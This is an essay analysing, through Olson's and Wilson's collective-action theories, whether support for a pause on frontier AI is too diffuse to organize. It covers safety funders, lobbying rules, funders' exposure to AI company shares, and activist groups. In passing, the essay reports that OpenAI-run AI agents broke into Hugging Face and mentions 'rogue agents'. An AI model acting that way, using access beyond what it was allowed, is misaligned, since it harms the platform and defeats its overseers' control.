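# Whether AI Safety's Constituency Is Really Diffuse

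## The collective action argument and what it says about AI safety

A pause on frontier AI is a binding halt to training AI models more capable than existing ones. People who want one argue that such models could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to make them safe. Whether a legislature would pass a pause and keep it in force depends partly on its constituency, meaning the people and organizations that would act politically for it rather than just tell a pollster they approve. According to a common argument, this constituency is bound to be weak. A pause would cost a few very rich companies a great deal, so they would fight it, while the benefits would be spread across everybody in portions too small or too uncertain for anyone to fight for.

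The argument applies a theory from the American economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson wrote about farmers, unions and trade associations, and people who apply his theory to AI tend to leave out the conditions he attached to it.

### Olson's model

Olson argued that people who share an interest won't necessarily band together to pursue it, even if they are rational, self-interested and in complete agreement about what they want. Political scientists of his day mostly assumed that they would, just as one person pursues an interest of their own. Olson's reason is that groups seek what he calls collective goods, which nobody can keep other members from enjoying once anyone in the group has obtained them. If a lobby for lower property taxes wins a rebate, for example, every owner in the county gets it, including those who gave the lobby nothing. Every owner wants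 the rebate but would rather the neighbors paid for the lobbying. The collective action problem is that if enough owners reason this way, there is no lobby and no rebate.

Olson stated the condition for escaping it in a few symbols. Let V be the total gain to the group, C the cost of obtaining it, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one particular member. That member's own gain is F × V, and it pays them to cover the whole bill alone when

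F × V > C, or equivalently F > C / V.

A group may therefore stand to gain a thousand times what a campaign would cost and still not run one, if no single member's share of the gain is big enough to justify paying for it alone. Adding members makes a campaign less likely, because each member's share shrinks. A larger group is also less likely to have a few members whose combined share is big enough for them to agree to run one together, and finding, persuading and coordinating people gets harder as their number grows.

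Suppose, using invented figures, that a law restricting AI would be worth $100 billion to the 330 million residents of the United States, and that a campaign to pass it would cost $50 million. The total gain would be 2,000 times the cost, but each resident would gain only about $300, so none would profit from funding the campaign alone. Now suppose that the same law would cost one AI company $20 billion. Spending $50 million to oppose it would be worthwhile for the company if doing so lowered the law's chance of passing by more than a quarter of one percentage point.

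Splitting the $50 million cost of a campaign into $50 gifts doesn't give citizens a financial reason to donate. If the full campaign would raise the law's chances by ten percentage points and every dollar contributes equally, a $50 gift raises them by one part in ten million, which is worth about three-thousandths of a cent to the giver. So only the law's opponent campaigns, even though the law would do five times as much good as harm, measured in dollars.

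An interest is concentrated when each member of a small group would gain more from acting than it would cost, and diffuse when so many people share the stake that no one would gain enough to pay for action. In this example, the threshold is $50 million, because anyone who stood to gain more than that would fund the campaign alone.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson's model describes one group at a time, but most laws have both winners and losers. James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or widely spread. He tried out the idea in *Political Organizations* and developed it in the last chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). *Models of Regulation*, a 1982 review of that book by the lawyer James DeLong, lists Wilson's names for the four combinations. The examples in the table come from *Assessing the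 Lay of the Land*, a chapter of The Political Analyst's Toolkit, a Princeton teaching text.

| | Concentrated costs | Diffuse costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated benefits** | Interest group politics (unions against employers over workplace safety) | Client politics (price supports for sugar growers) |
| **Diffuse benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) | Majoritarian politics (the creation of Social Security in 1935) |

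On the usual view, a pause belongs in the lower left cell. The companies that train frontier models, their investors and their chip suppliers would bear the cost, while the whole population would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. Wilson called this cell "entrepreneurial" because a politician or activist has to do the organizing that the beneficiaries will not do for themselves. The Toolkit warns that a program usually fails when only its opponents are organized. Asteroid defense, which the Toolkit classes as majoritarian, would also protect against a global catastrophe and also lacks a strong lobby, but unlike a pause it has almost no opponents.

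After a shock such as a massacre or a train wreck, the public briefly pays attention, and a policy entrepreneur with a bill ready may get it passed. Opponents usually respond by asking for more study, because they will still care about the bill after public attention has faded.

The placement changes if some groups would gain directly from the restriction. A union whose members would keep their jobs if the next model never arrived, or a town that would avoid a power-hungry data center, would receive a concentrated benefit. The pause would then move into interest group politics, where two organized sides meet and the proposal has a better chance. The Toolkit calls deliberately bringing about such a move "judo politics". American trade negotiators recruited exporters to offset the industries that tariffs protected. The reformers who closed dozens of tax loopholes in 1986 mobilized the taxpayers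 who would gain from lower rates. Representative Henry Waxman helped people with rare diseases organize, and Congress then passed a law subsidizing drugs for them.

In all of these cases, though, the recruits stood to gain from the same law the entrepreneur wanted. A group that would gain from a different restriction adds support for that restriction only. A publisher that wants AI companies to pay for the books they train on gives a payment bill a concentrated backer, but adds no support for the pause. Much of the disagreement over how diffuse AI safety's support is concerns whether to count such publishers.

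Two objections to Wilson's scheme bear on AI. The Toolkit sorts groups by whether they are organized and drops Wilson's distinction between concentrated and diffuse, on the ground that politics itself decides who bears a program's costs and who gets its benefits. Legislators can write a law to create winners. A pause that came with retraining money, for example, would have identifiable beneficiaries. Peter Schuck's objection, which DeLong calls crucial, is that often no one knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. A translator's gain from a pause depends on what the next model would have done to the market for translation, and neither the translator nor the AI company knows that. This uncertainty probably hurts a pause's supporters more than the company, because the company at least knows what spending a pause would waste.

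The losses from a pause are also spread more widely than the table suggests. Everyone who would have used the better models loses something, including patients who might have had a treatment sooner. Those people are no easier to organize than the beneficiaries of safety, but the companies can speak in their name.

### The claim as people make it about AI

Advocates of AI safety describe their own position in similar terms. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* describes the people who work on AI's harms as a "growing but small" group with "nowhere near the financial capital" that large technology companies put into lobbying against safety rules. The center, itself an advocacy group, reported that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $380,000 in 2023 to $1.13 million in 2024, and that Microsoft spent nearly $20 million over the same two years. *How Do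 AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, notes that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of that year's lobbyists.

These figures show an imbalance, but they are imprecise and dated. Microsoft lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and a lobbyist often has many clients. The figures also predate the 2026 election spending, in which both sides took part. And a few donors could close a budget gap in a year, whereas the claim about diffuseness concerns why the gap would exist and keep reopening.

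The strongest version of that claim goes as follows. The people a pause would protect include foreigners and people not yet born, who cannot vote in the country that passes it. They would benefit by avoiding a disaster, so even afterwards no one could identify a person the pause had saved. The Toolkit similarly says that future victims of gun violence cannot organize because they "don't even know who they are". A safety movement also cannot limit this protection to its paying members, so people would benefit without joining. The companies, by contrast, know who they are and roughly what they would lose, and they already employ lobbyists.

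Gregory Dickinson, a law professor who opposes new technology statutes, draws a different conclusion from Olson. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Olson for the view that badly designed restrictions on technology have "concentrated benefits and diffuse costs". In his account, the benefits go to incumbents such as Google and Facebook, which are well placed to shape the rules meant to constrain them. If the same were true of a pause, it would be a case of client politics, and the largest AI companies would be its most likely sponsors.

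The worry fits licensing and compliance rules better than it fits a halt. A large company can absorb paperwork costs that would put a start-up out of business, but a ban on training more capable models stops the leading companies from doing what keeps them ahead. A leading company might conceivably want the race frozen, but only if it preferred that to the revenue from its next model. In the 17 interviews with experts on American AI policy that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024, most interviewees who discussed industry capture of the rules feared the opposite of what Dickinson describes, that it would produce weak regulation or none. The usual view that big developers would be among those who lose from a pause seems right.

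### Exceptions to the theory

Olson thought that some shared interests would be served. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay for it alone. Small groups often qualify. In the illustration above, any group of fewer than 2,000 equal members would be privileged, because each would have more than $50 million at stake. A very large group can also qualify if its members are unequal enough. For example, a landowner with vast estates may find it worthwhile to pay for a tax campaign that also benefits every cottager in the county. Whether a group is privileged therefore depends on how much its largest beneficiary stands to gain, which cannot be worked out from the number of members alone.

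A privileged group still tends to buy too little of the shared good. The member who pays stops once the last dollar spent brings that member only a dollar in return. If that member receives a tenth of the total gain, another dollar would still bring the group ten dollars. The other members already enjoy what the big member has bought, so they have little reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

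AI safety may be privileged in this sense, since a few wealthy donors pay for a large part of the work. Olson wrote in a footnote that if a movement promises infinite or incalculably large benefits, even a minute share of them could exceed a member's costs, so a rather large group might behave like a privileged one. He was thinking of utopias, but the same reasoning applies to preventing extinction.

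If survival has a finite value, a donation costs more than it returns, at least for selfish people. Suppose that a pause would cut each American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and that each values this at $100,000, over 300 times the stake in the earlier example. A $50 gift to the same campaign would still buy its giver only one cent's worth of safety. A billionaire who paid the entire $50 million would get a ten-point better chance of a $100,000 benefit, which is worth $10,000. Billionaires may value their own survival more highly than that, but they would have to value it 5,000 times as highly to break even.

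A very slight concern for other people changes the result. The gain to all Americans would total $33 trillion, so raising its probability by ten percentage points is worth $3.3 trillion. A donor who values a stranger's dollar at even one sixty-thousandth of their own would come out ahead. Wealth combined with a little altruism therefore makes a safety funder possible, and Olson's model, which mostly assumes self-interest, does not explain altruism well. Olson himself judged the theory "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, meaning those that speak for people other than their own supporters. Counting the donor's moral satisfaction as a private benefit would rescue the theory, but he saw that it would then be true by definition. This matters for the argument about a pause because an important part of the constituency for AI safety lies in the one area where Olson warned readers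 not to expect much from his theory.

Large groups without such a donor need what Olson called selective incentives, meaning benefits that only contributors receive or penalties for those who don't contribute. On his account, political strength is a by-product of an organization that people need for some other reason. His best example is the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby that grew from 163,000 members in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947. Farmers joined because the bureau's insurance companies and cooperatives normally reserved their benefits for members, not because of the lobbying, and membership seems to have grown fastest when the bureau's policies were least popular. The National Farmers Organization tried to do without such businesses and had great trouble finding members.

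For AI, this suggests looking at existing organizations. A union has dues, staff and a contract whose protections its members want, so it can add AI to its agenda without having to solve the collective action problem again. A trade association of publishers can do the same. But such an organization will pursue AI policy only as far as its original purpose requires.

Jack Walker, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, identified another way groups can organize despite the free-rider problem. In a 1983 article based on a survey of several hundred national groups, he reported that most citizen groups, which are open to anyone who shares their cause, had started with money from outside their membership. It came from foundations, wealthy individuals, government agencies and other associations, which Walker called patrons. When a patron pays for a group's political work, free riding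 among the members matters much less. The Toolkit similarly describes American public interest groups as funded by some mixture of rich individuals, foundations and members' dues. Walker's evidence seriously weakens any inference from "the beneficiaries are diffuse" to "nobody will organize". However, the group then depends on its patron, which can lose interest or money, or acquire interests of its own on the other side.

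Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist at Harvard Business School, goes further. His 2012 book *Strength in Numbers* argues that diffuse interests often win, partly because they are diffuse. A policy that benefits everyone has a legitimacy that a company lobbying for its own profits lacks. In Trumbull's cases, largely from consumer politics in Europe and the United States, activists formed what he calls legitimacy coalitions with officials or parts of an industry, built around a story about the public interest. Others found it worthwhile to act in consumers' name even though consumers had hardly organized.

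It is hard to judge how far this carries over to a pause. Consumer laws mostly regulate how companies sell their products, and the companies adapt and stay in business. A pause would forbid the leading developers from doing what their investors are paying for, so they would probably resist harder and for longer. Supporters of a pause would also need a coalition like the one Trumbull describes, with officials or industries that have some reason to take up the cause. Still, if he is right, a diffuse interest with a persuasive public case and a few well-placed allies is in a much better position than the calculation about $300 a head implies.

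### What to ask about each group

Several groups use, or might use, money, votes or bargaining power to push for restrictions on AI: philanthropic funders, activist networks, opponents of local data centers, copyright holders, creative-sector unions and workers afraid of losing their jobs. Together they look like a large coalition, but whether they form a constituency for a pause depends on facts that differ by group.

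Whether a group organizes depends partly on how much each member has at stake. The group's total stake is a poor guide, as Olson's condition shows. A record company with a billion dollars of music rights will hire lawyers, while millions of office workers with more at stake between them may do nothing. Organizing also depends on who pays for it. Members' dues, a parent organization with other business, and a single wealthy patron can all fund the same campaign this year, but the funding may dry up at different times or for different reasons, and a pause of several years would outlast many budgets.

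Some of these groups want a halt to training. Others want payment, a contract clause, a different site for a building, or a say in how employers use existing models. An AI company can grant most of those requests and keep training. The better organized a group is around such a demand, the more easily the company can settle with it, and the less a campaign for a pause can rely on its continued support.

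## Philanthropic funders and their exposure to AI company shares

About a dozen grantmakers pay for most of the organized work on AI safety, and one pays for more than half. They are patrons in Walker's sense, so the groups they fund can work without dues-paying members. But a long pause in AI development would need their support for years, and a growing part of their money comes from shares in the companies it would restrain.

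### Who gives, and how much

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The figures in the table come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list by Manifund, which is itself a small funder and last updated the list on November 1. The shares are the listed amounts divided by the listed totals.

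| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | – | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | 6% | $138M | 7% |
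| Total | $566M | | $1,852M | |

Coefficient's giving more than doubles between the two years. Its share still falls, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation has started to give and Longview, which advises rich donors, aimed to move over three times as much as before.

These percentages are rough, because the list counts some dollars twice. In 2025, for example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants and has its own row in the bulletin. Some of Moskovitz's money is also listed under other funders. He is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund. If all of Coefficient's money were his and Tuna's (other donors supply some of it), the couple would account for about 56% of the 2026 total. Manifund thinks the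 overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

Other errors have the opposite effect. Coefficient's public database omits some of its biggest recent grants, including one of $160 million. The billion dollars is a sum of commitments, some of which grantees will spend over several years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations). Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

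The budget gap that safety advocates complained about in 2024 has narrowed a good deal, at least in total. Whether this helps bring about a pause depends on how the money is spent.

### Money for research and money for restriction

Most of the money funds research. The $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Another $10 million will help start an institute to bring mathematicians into the field.

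Research of this kind could strengthen the case for a pause by finding evidence that new models are dangerous, or weaken it by making the next model look safe enough to train. AI companies have little reason to oppose such research and often use the results. After AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate.

It's harder to say how much goes to policy. Coefficient's published figures for its AI work don't include a policy total, although it has a policy team in Washington and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead it. The smaller GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German technology investor launched in September 2026 with €50 million over three to seven years, lists international agreements and their verification among its subjects. An international pause would need both. But policy grants also pay for many things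 besides restriction, such as government hiring, technical standards and studies of the labor market.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), is unusual in naming restrictions on AI as a priority. According to Manifund, he wants to fund efforts toward data center certification, speed limits, liability laws, labeling rules, veto committees and off-switches, some of which could form part of a pause. He also funds what he considers good uses of AI, such as healthcare tools. The OpenAI Foundation lists life sciences, "AI resilience" and civil society as its main programs. Resilience covers defenses against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, all of which OpenAI could work on without delaying a training run.

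Tallinn is contributing $34.1 million to SFF's main 2026 round and offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons. Even if he spent all of this on restriction, it would be about 2.4% of the $1.85 billion on Manifund's list for 2026. Other donors certainly fund some work on restriction too, so the whole field's share could be higher, but $1.85 billion is still far more than the budget of a pause movement.

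A funder can also restrict what its grantees say. The company that runs SFF's grant process has said it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant after finding some of the recipient's public statements objectionable. The company also set up a panel of nine outside organizations to advise on disputed grants. This caution is understandable, since a donor shares the blame for what its grantees do, but a protest group that relies on such a fund has to worry about how its slogans will sound to the funder as well as to the public.

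The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that the bulletin leaves out of its totals, has the largest endowment of any organization that has publicly called for a halt. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Most of its wealth comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million at the time, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

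FLI runs its own campaigns and also makes grants. Manifund counts eight grants for 2025, totaling $7.08 million, including $2.3 million for a center on AI risk management and $1 million for HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. FLI also pays creators to make videos and other content about the dangers of AI. Its fortune did not come from shares in AI companies, so a pause would threaten its budget less than those of most funders.

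### What charities may spend on lobbying

American tax law makes it easier to turn a fortune into research than into a campaign for a bill. Most nonprofits that take tax-deductible gifts are "501(c)(3)" organizations, after a section of the tax code. They may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do. The law doesn't define "substantial", so many charities choose a spending test instead. A charity under this test may spend on lobbying up to

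- 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending on its mission,
- 15% of the next $500,000,
- 10% of the next $500,000, and
- 5% of the rest, with an overall limit of $1 million.

A charity's lobbying allowance stops growing once its budget reaches $17 million. OpenAI alone spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying in 2024. A charity may spend at most a quarter of its allowance on urging the general public to contact legislators, which is what a mass campaign for a pause would mostly do.

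Private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor or family, face stricter rules. The government taxes their lobbying so heavily that they avoid it. A foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limit, but it may not earmark the grant for lobbying. Donors who want to push a bill can instead give to a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization, which may lobby without limit, but they can't deduct those gifts from their taxes.

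The rules allow charities to do a good deal of policy work. A charity can publish a study that favors a pause, brief officials on the risks and train future staff, and none of this counts as lobbying if it presents the facts fairly and doesn't urge readers to act on a particular bill. Several charities can each use their own lobbying allowance. But a donor can't simply move money already in a foundation into a campaign when a vote approaches. A company faces no such limits when it lobbies against the bill, though it can't deduct the expense.

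### How a pause would reduce giving

A share's price reflects the profits investors expect, and much of the profit they expect from OpenAI and Anthropic depends on models that don't exist yet. The companies couldn't train those models during a pause. They could still sell their existing models and would save the cost of training, so the shares would keep some value, but investors who had paid for rapid growth would want to sell. Donors who held the shares would become poorer, and those who gave away a steady fraction of their wealth each year would give less.

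Giving might start to fall before the law passed, because share prices would drop once investors thought a pause was likely. Supporters of the pause would also need money most at that point, to win the vote and prepare for enforcement.

KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. Employees have pledged shares too. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, by the Axios journalist Bradley Olson (2026), describes a program for early hires in which Anthropic matched each donation three to one. The company says about half of its employees take part in donation matching.

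Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised 5% of its own shares to a new public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price. Anthropic has ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving, so the fund won't pay for a pause campaign, whatever the share price. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Bradley Olson valued at about $130 billion.

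Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimated that all this could add some $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He did so in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The figure rests on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If they gave away a tenth each year, the result would be

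$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year.

If a pause halved the value of the shares, the same rate would yield $18.5 billion. AI safety would get only part of either sum, because these donors also care about global health, animal welfare and other causes. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, since Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Donors may also not give all they have pledged. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) notes that not every billionaire who signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, has followed through.

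TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes from Ransohoff's model that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies shrinks too. This is probably right about future funding, but it overstates how much existing funding depends on those valuations. Most of what Coefficient has given away came from the Facebook fortune, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Meta also trains AI models, but a pause would threaten a much smaller part of its business than of Anthropic's.

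Moskovitz and Tuna have a direct stake in Anthropic. Coacci reports that they moved shares worth $500 million into a "nonprofit vehicle" so that the returns could go back into giving. The article doesn't identify the vehicle as Good Ventures, so Good Ventures may not own the shares. Their present value isn't public either. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, around an eighth of its value at listing. If the vehicle kept the shares and the $500 million figure dates from about then, they would now be worth up to $4 billion. That is a large sum, but the couple's fortune was about $20 billion even before the rise.

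Several other safety funders also bought into Anthropic early. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021, and Anthropic's announcement also listed Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, as investors. Each of the four is behind a funder on Manifund's list. Some may have sold their shares since. Tallinn is the donor most openly in favor of restricting AI, even though a pause would stop a company he invested in. His record suggests that owning AI shares doesn't determine what a person will fund.

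Some funders have avoided ties to AI companies. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It expected to mobilize about $100 million in 2026, so refusing such gifts doesn't necessarily keep a funder small. But it accounts for only 5% of the list.

The expected windfall from AI shares matters even to funders who own none, because they plan around it. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), Coefficient Giving explains that Good Ventures is spending faster on global health partly because it expects far more money to arrive from itself and others. Coefficient says it is expanding its AI grants now for a similar reason, so that organizations will be ready to use the new funds. If AI development were paused before the windfall arrived, Good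 Ventures would already have spent some of its Facebook money, and the AI money expected to follow might not arrive.

There has already been a smaller case of this in AI safety. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, started in February 2022 and committed about $160 million within months, much of it to AI safety and related causes. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, some grantees never received what they had been promised, and others had to consider returning money they had spent. Their problem was the same in kind because a single asset had backed their budgets, although fraud caused FTX's collapse and a pause would leave AI companies with real products to sell.

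Exposure also changes what a campaign costs its donor. Take the invented campaign from the account of Olson's theory, which costs $50 million and raises the chance of a pause by ten percentage points. Suppose that the donor owns $10 billion in AI shares and that a pause would halve their value. The expected loss on the shares is

10% × $5 billion = $500 million,

ten times the price of the campaign. A donor without such shares pays $50 million for the same result, and this one in effect pays $550 million.

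An altruistic donor might still go ahead. On the earlier assumptions, the campaign was worth $3.3 trillion to other Americans, so a donor would need to value a stranger's dollar at about one six-thousandth of their own. That is up from one sixty-thousandth before, but it is still very little altruism. But those assumptions included a firm belief that a pause would reduce the risk of death by a full percentage point. People who doubt that a pause would work could easily persuade themselves that it wouldn't, and $500 million is a strong incentive to do so. Many holders of Anthropic shares got them because they thought careful people should build frontier AI, and they would probably be skeptical of a pause even if they had sold every share.

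### The charge that the money buys influence for AI companies

Critics made a harsher version of this argument when the sums were smaller. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described how Open Philanthropy had built a presence in the capital. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of technology fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. Horizon fellows worked in the offices of senators writing AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology policy center at Georgetown University and more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a think tank.

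The same people had ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One of Open Philanthropy's program officers sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. RAND's chief executive was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

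Critics said this network served the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that talk of extinction distracted legislators from harms such as bias, misinformation and copyright infringement, where regulation might cost the companies money. She also thought that requiring licenses for advanced AI, as some in the network favored, would entrench the few companies able to comply. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that routing money through Horizon helped hide its source.

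The organizations denied this. Horizon's director said that it didn't pursue particular policies or screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk, and RAND said that funders couldn't influence its findings. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, called the idea of a financial motive misguided. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not start-ups, whose models were less dangerous. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

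Like Dickinson's worry about incumbents, the charge applies better to licensing than to a pause, which would stop OpenAI and Anthropic first. A donor who wanted to enrich those companies would be unlikely to fund advocacy for one. But a critic can point out that safety donors mostly fund research and advice that the companies can accept instead, as one would also expect from a network friendly to them. This pattern also has innocent explanations, such as tax law that favors research and many grantmakers' sincere doubt that a pause is achievable. The spending figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

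Moskovitz's promise addresses personal profit but not the institutional problem. If the returns on Anthropic shares go into a grant budget, the budget grows when Anthropic does well. Even honest grantmakers may then hesitate to fund something that would shrink next year's grants.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and these investments can leave it with equity. In October 2026, it changed its practice so that it will immediately donate any such equity it receives in future to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. The charity says the purpose is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent" (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

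This removes a conflict of interest, since the malaria charity does no work on AI policy and Coefficient's own budget won't rise with the value of those companies. However, the policy covers only equity from Coefficient's own investments from now on, so it doesn't apply to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021. It also doesn't stop Coefficient from advising or taking money from donors who got rich at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* forbids employees to trade in companies on a restricted list and makes grant investigators disclose close relationships, but those rules apply to staff.

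Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That is a fair description of its giving so far, but it will become harder to defend if Anthropic's founders and employees choose Coefficient as a main channel for their donations, as Smith reports people expect. The Trump White House has already attacked Anthropic's links to effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving from which much of AI safety philanthropy grew. A pause bill whose supporters depended on the same donors would face that attack from the right, as well as the older charge that it serves the AI companies.

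### How long a patron stays

A pause lasting many years would also need funders who don't lose interest. The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security is a useful test because that field, like AI safety, tries to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, has few paying members, and relied heavily on one funder.

MacArthur, a large Chicago foundation, began funding work on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. By the late 2010s, it supplied around half of all foundation money for the field in some years. In 2015 it made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", aiming to reduce the world's stocks of weapons-usable material. An outside evaluation later found no clear route to that goal. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field, and it made a last round of grants to ease the effect of its departure.

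By rough estimates, philanthropies spent about $50 million a year on nuclear security before MacArthur left the field and a little over $30 million afterwards. Think tanks and university programs that had relied on MacArthur had to shrink or compete for the few funders left. New money replaced only part of what the field had lost. Longview, the donor adviser on Manifund's list, started a nuclear fund and hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, to help lead it. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made nuclear threats while MacArthur was still winding down its program, but the foundation did not return to the field.

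MacArthur funded nuclear work for more than three decades, longer than a skeptic about philanthropy might expect, through the end of the Cold War and long periods when the public hardly thought about nuclear weapons. Few pauses would need to last that long. But it should worry supporters of a pause that one foundation's review of its own strategy could remove so much of a field's funding within a couple of years, while the danger was growing.

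AI safety depends even more on Coefficient than nuclear security did on MacArthur, and its smaller funders have come and gone quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5–6 million a year, gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026, when a successor replaced it. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had paid out the money. Moskovitz and Tuna have backed the field for about a decade, but they want to give their fortune away as fast as they usefully can, whereas MacArthur manages its endowment to last indefinitely.

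The MacArthur Foundation now helps lead Humanity AI, a group of foundations that in October 2025 pledged $500 million over five years to give civil society more say in how AI develops. The Packard Foundation has contributed $2.3 million. These foundations have diversified endowments, so a fall in AI shares would hurt them much less than it would hurt Anthropic's founders.

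## Activist networks and local opponents of data centers

The people who march for a pause have had very little money, because most AI safety philanthropy goes to research. They belong to a handful of small groups whose members think frontier AI could kill everyone. Far more Americans have organized against data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. These local opponents mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise. They have stopped projects worth billions of dollars, which no pause group has come close to doing, but it is less clear that they want a pause.

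### Groups that want to stop or restrict frontier AI

PauseAI, which the Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, campaigns for a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose models. It has chapters in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters, yet it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. It raises money through donations, grants and a merchandise store. Volunteers do most of the work. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to give ten of them €175 a month for a year. It hoped this would be enough for someone who had been helping on weekends to lead a chapter.

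The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In 2025 it got more than 60 politicians to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and it helped organize a debate on AI safety in Parliament. All its money came from PauseAI's international body, which could promise support only until the middle of 2026 and expected to run out of money itself that October.

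*Thoughts on my relationship to EA* reports that PauseAI US, a separate organization, has a staff of three and a projected yearly budget of $440,000, about one four-thousandth of the money on Manifund's list for 2026. PauseAI US has started over 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails, an average of about nine per member of Congress if all of them went there.

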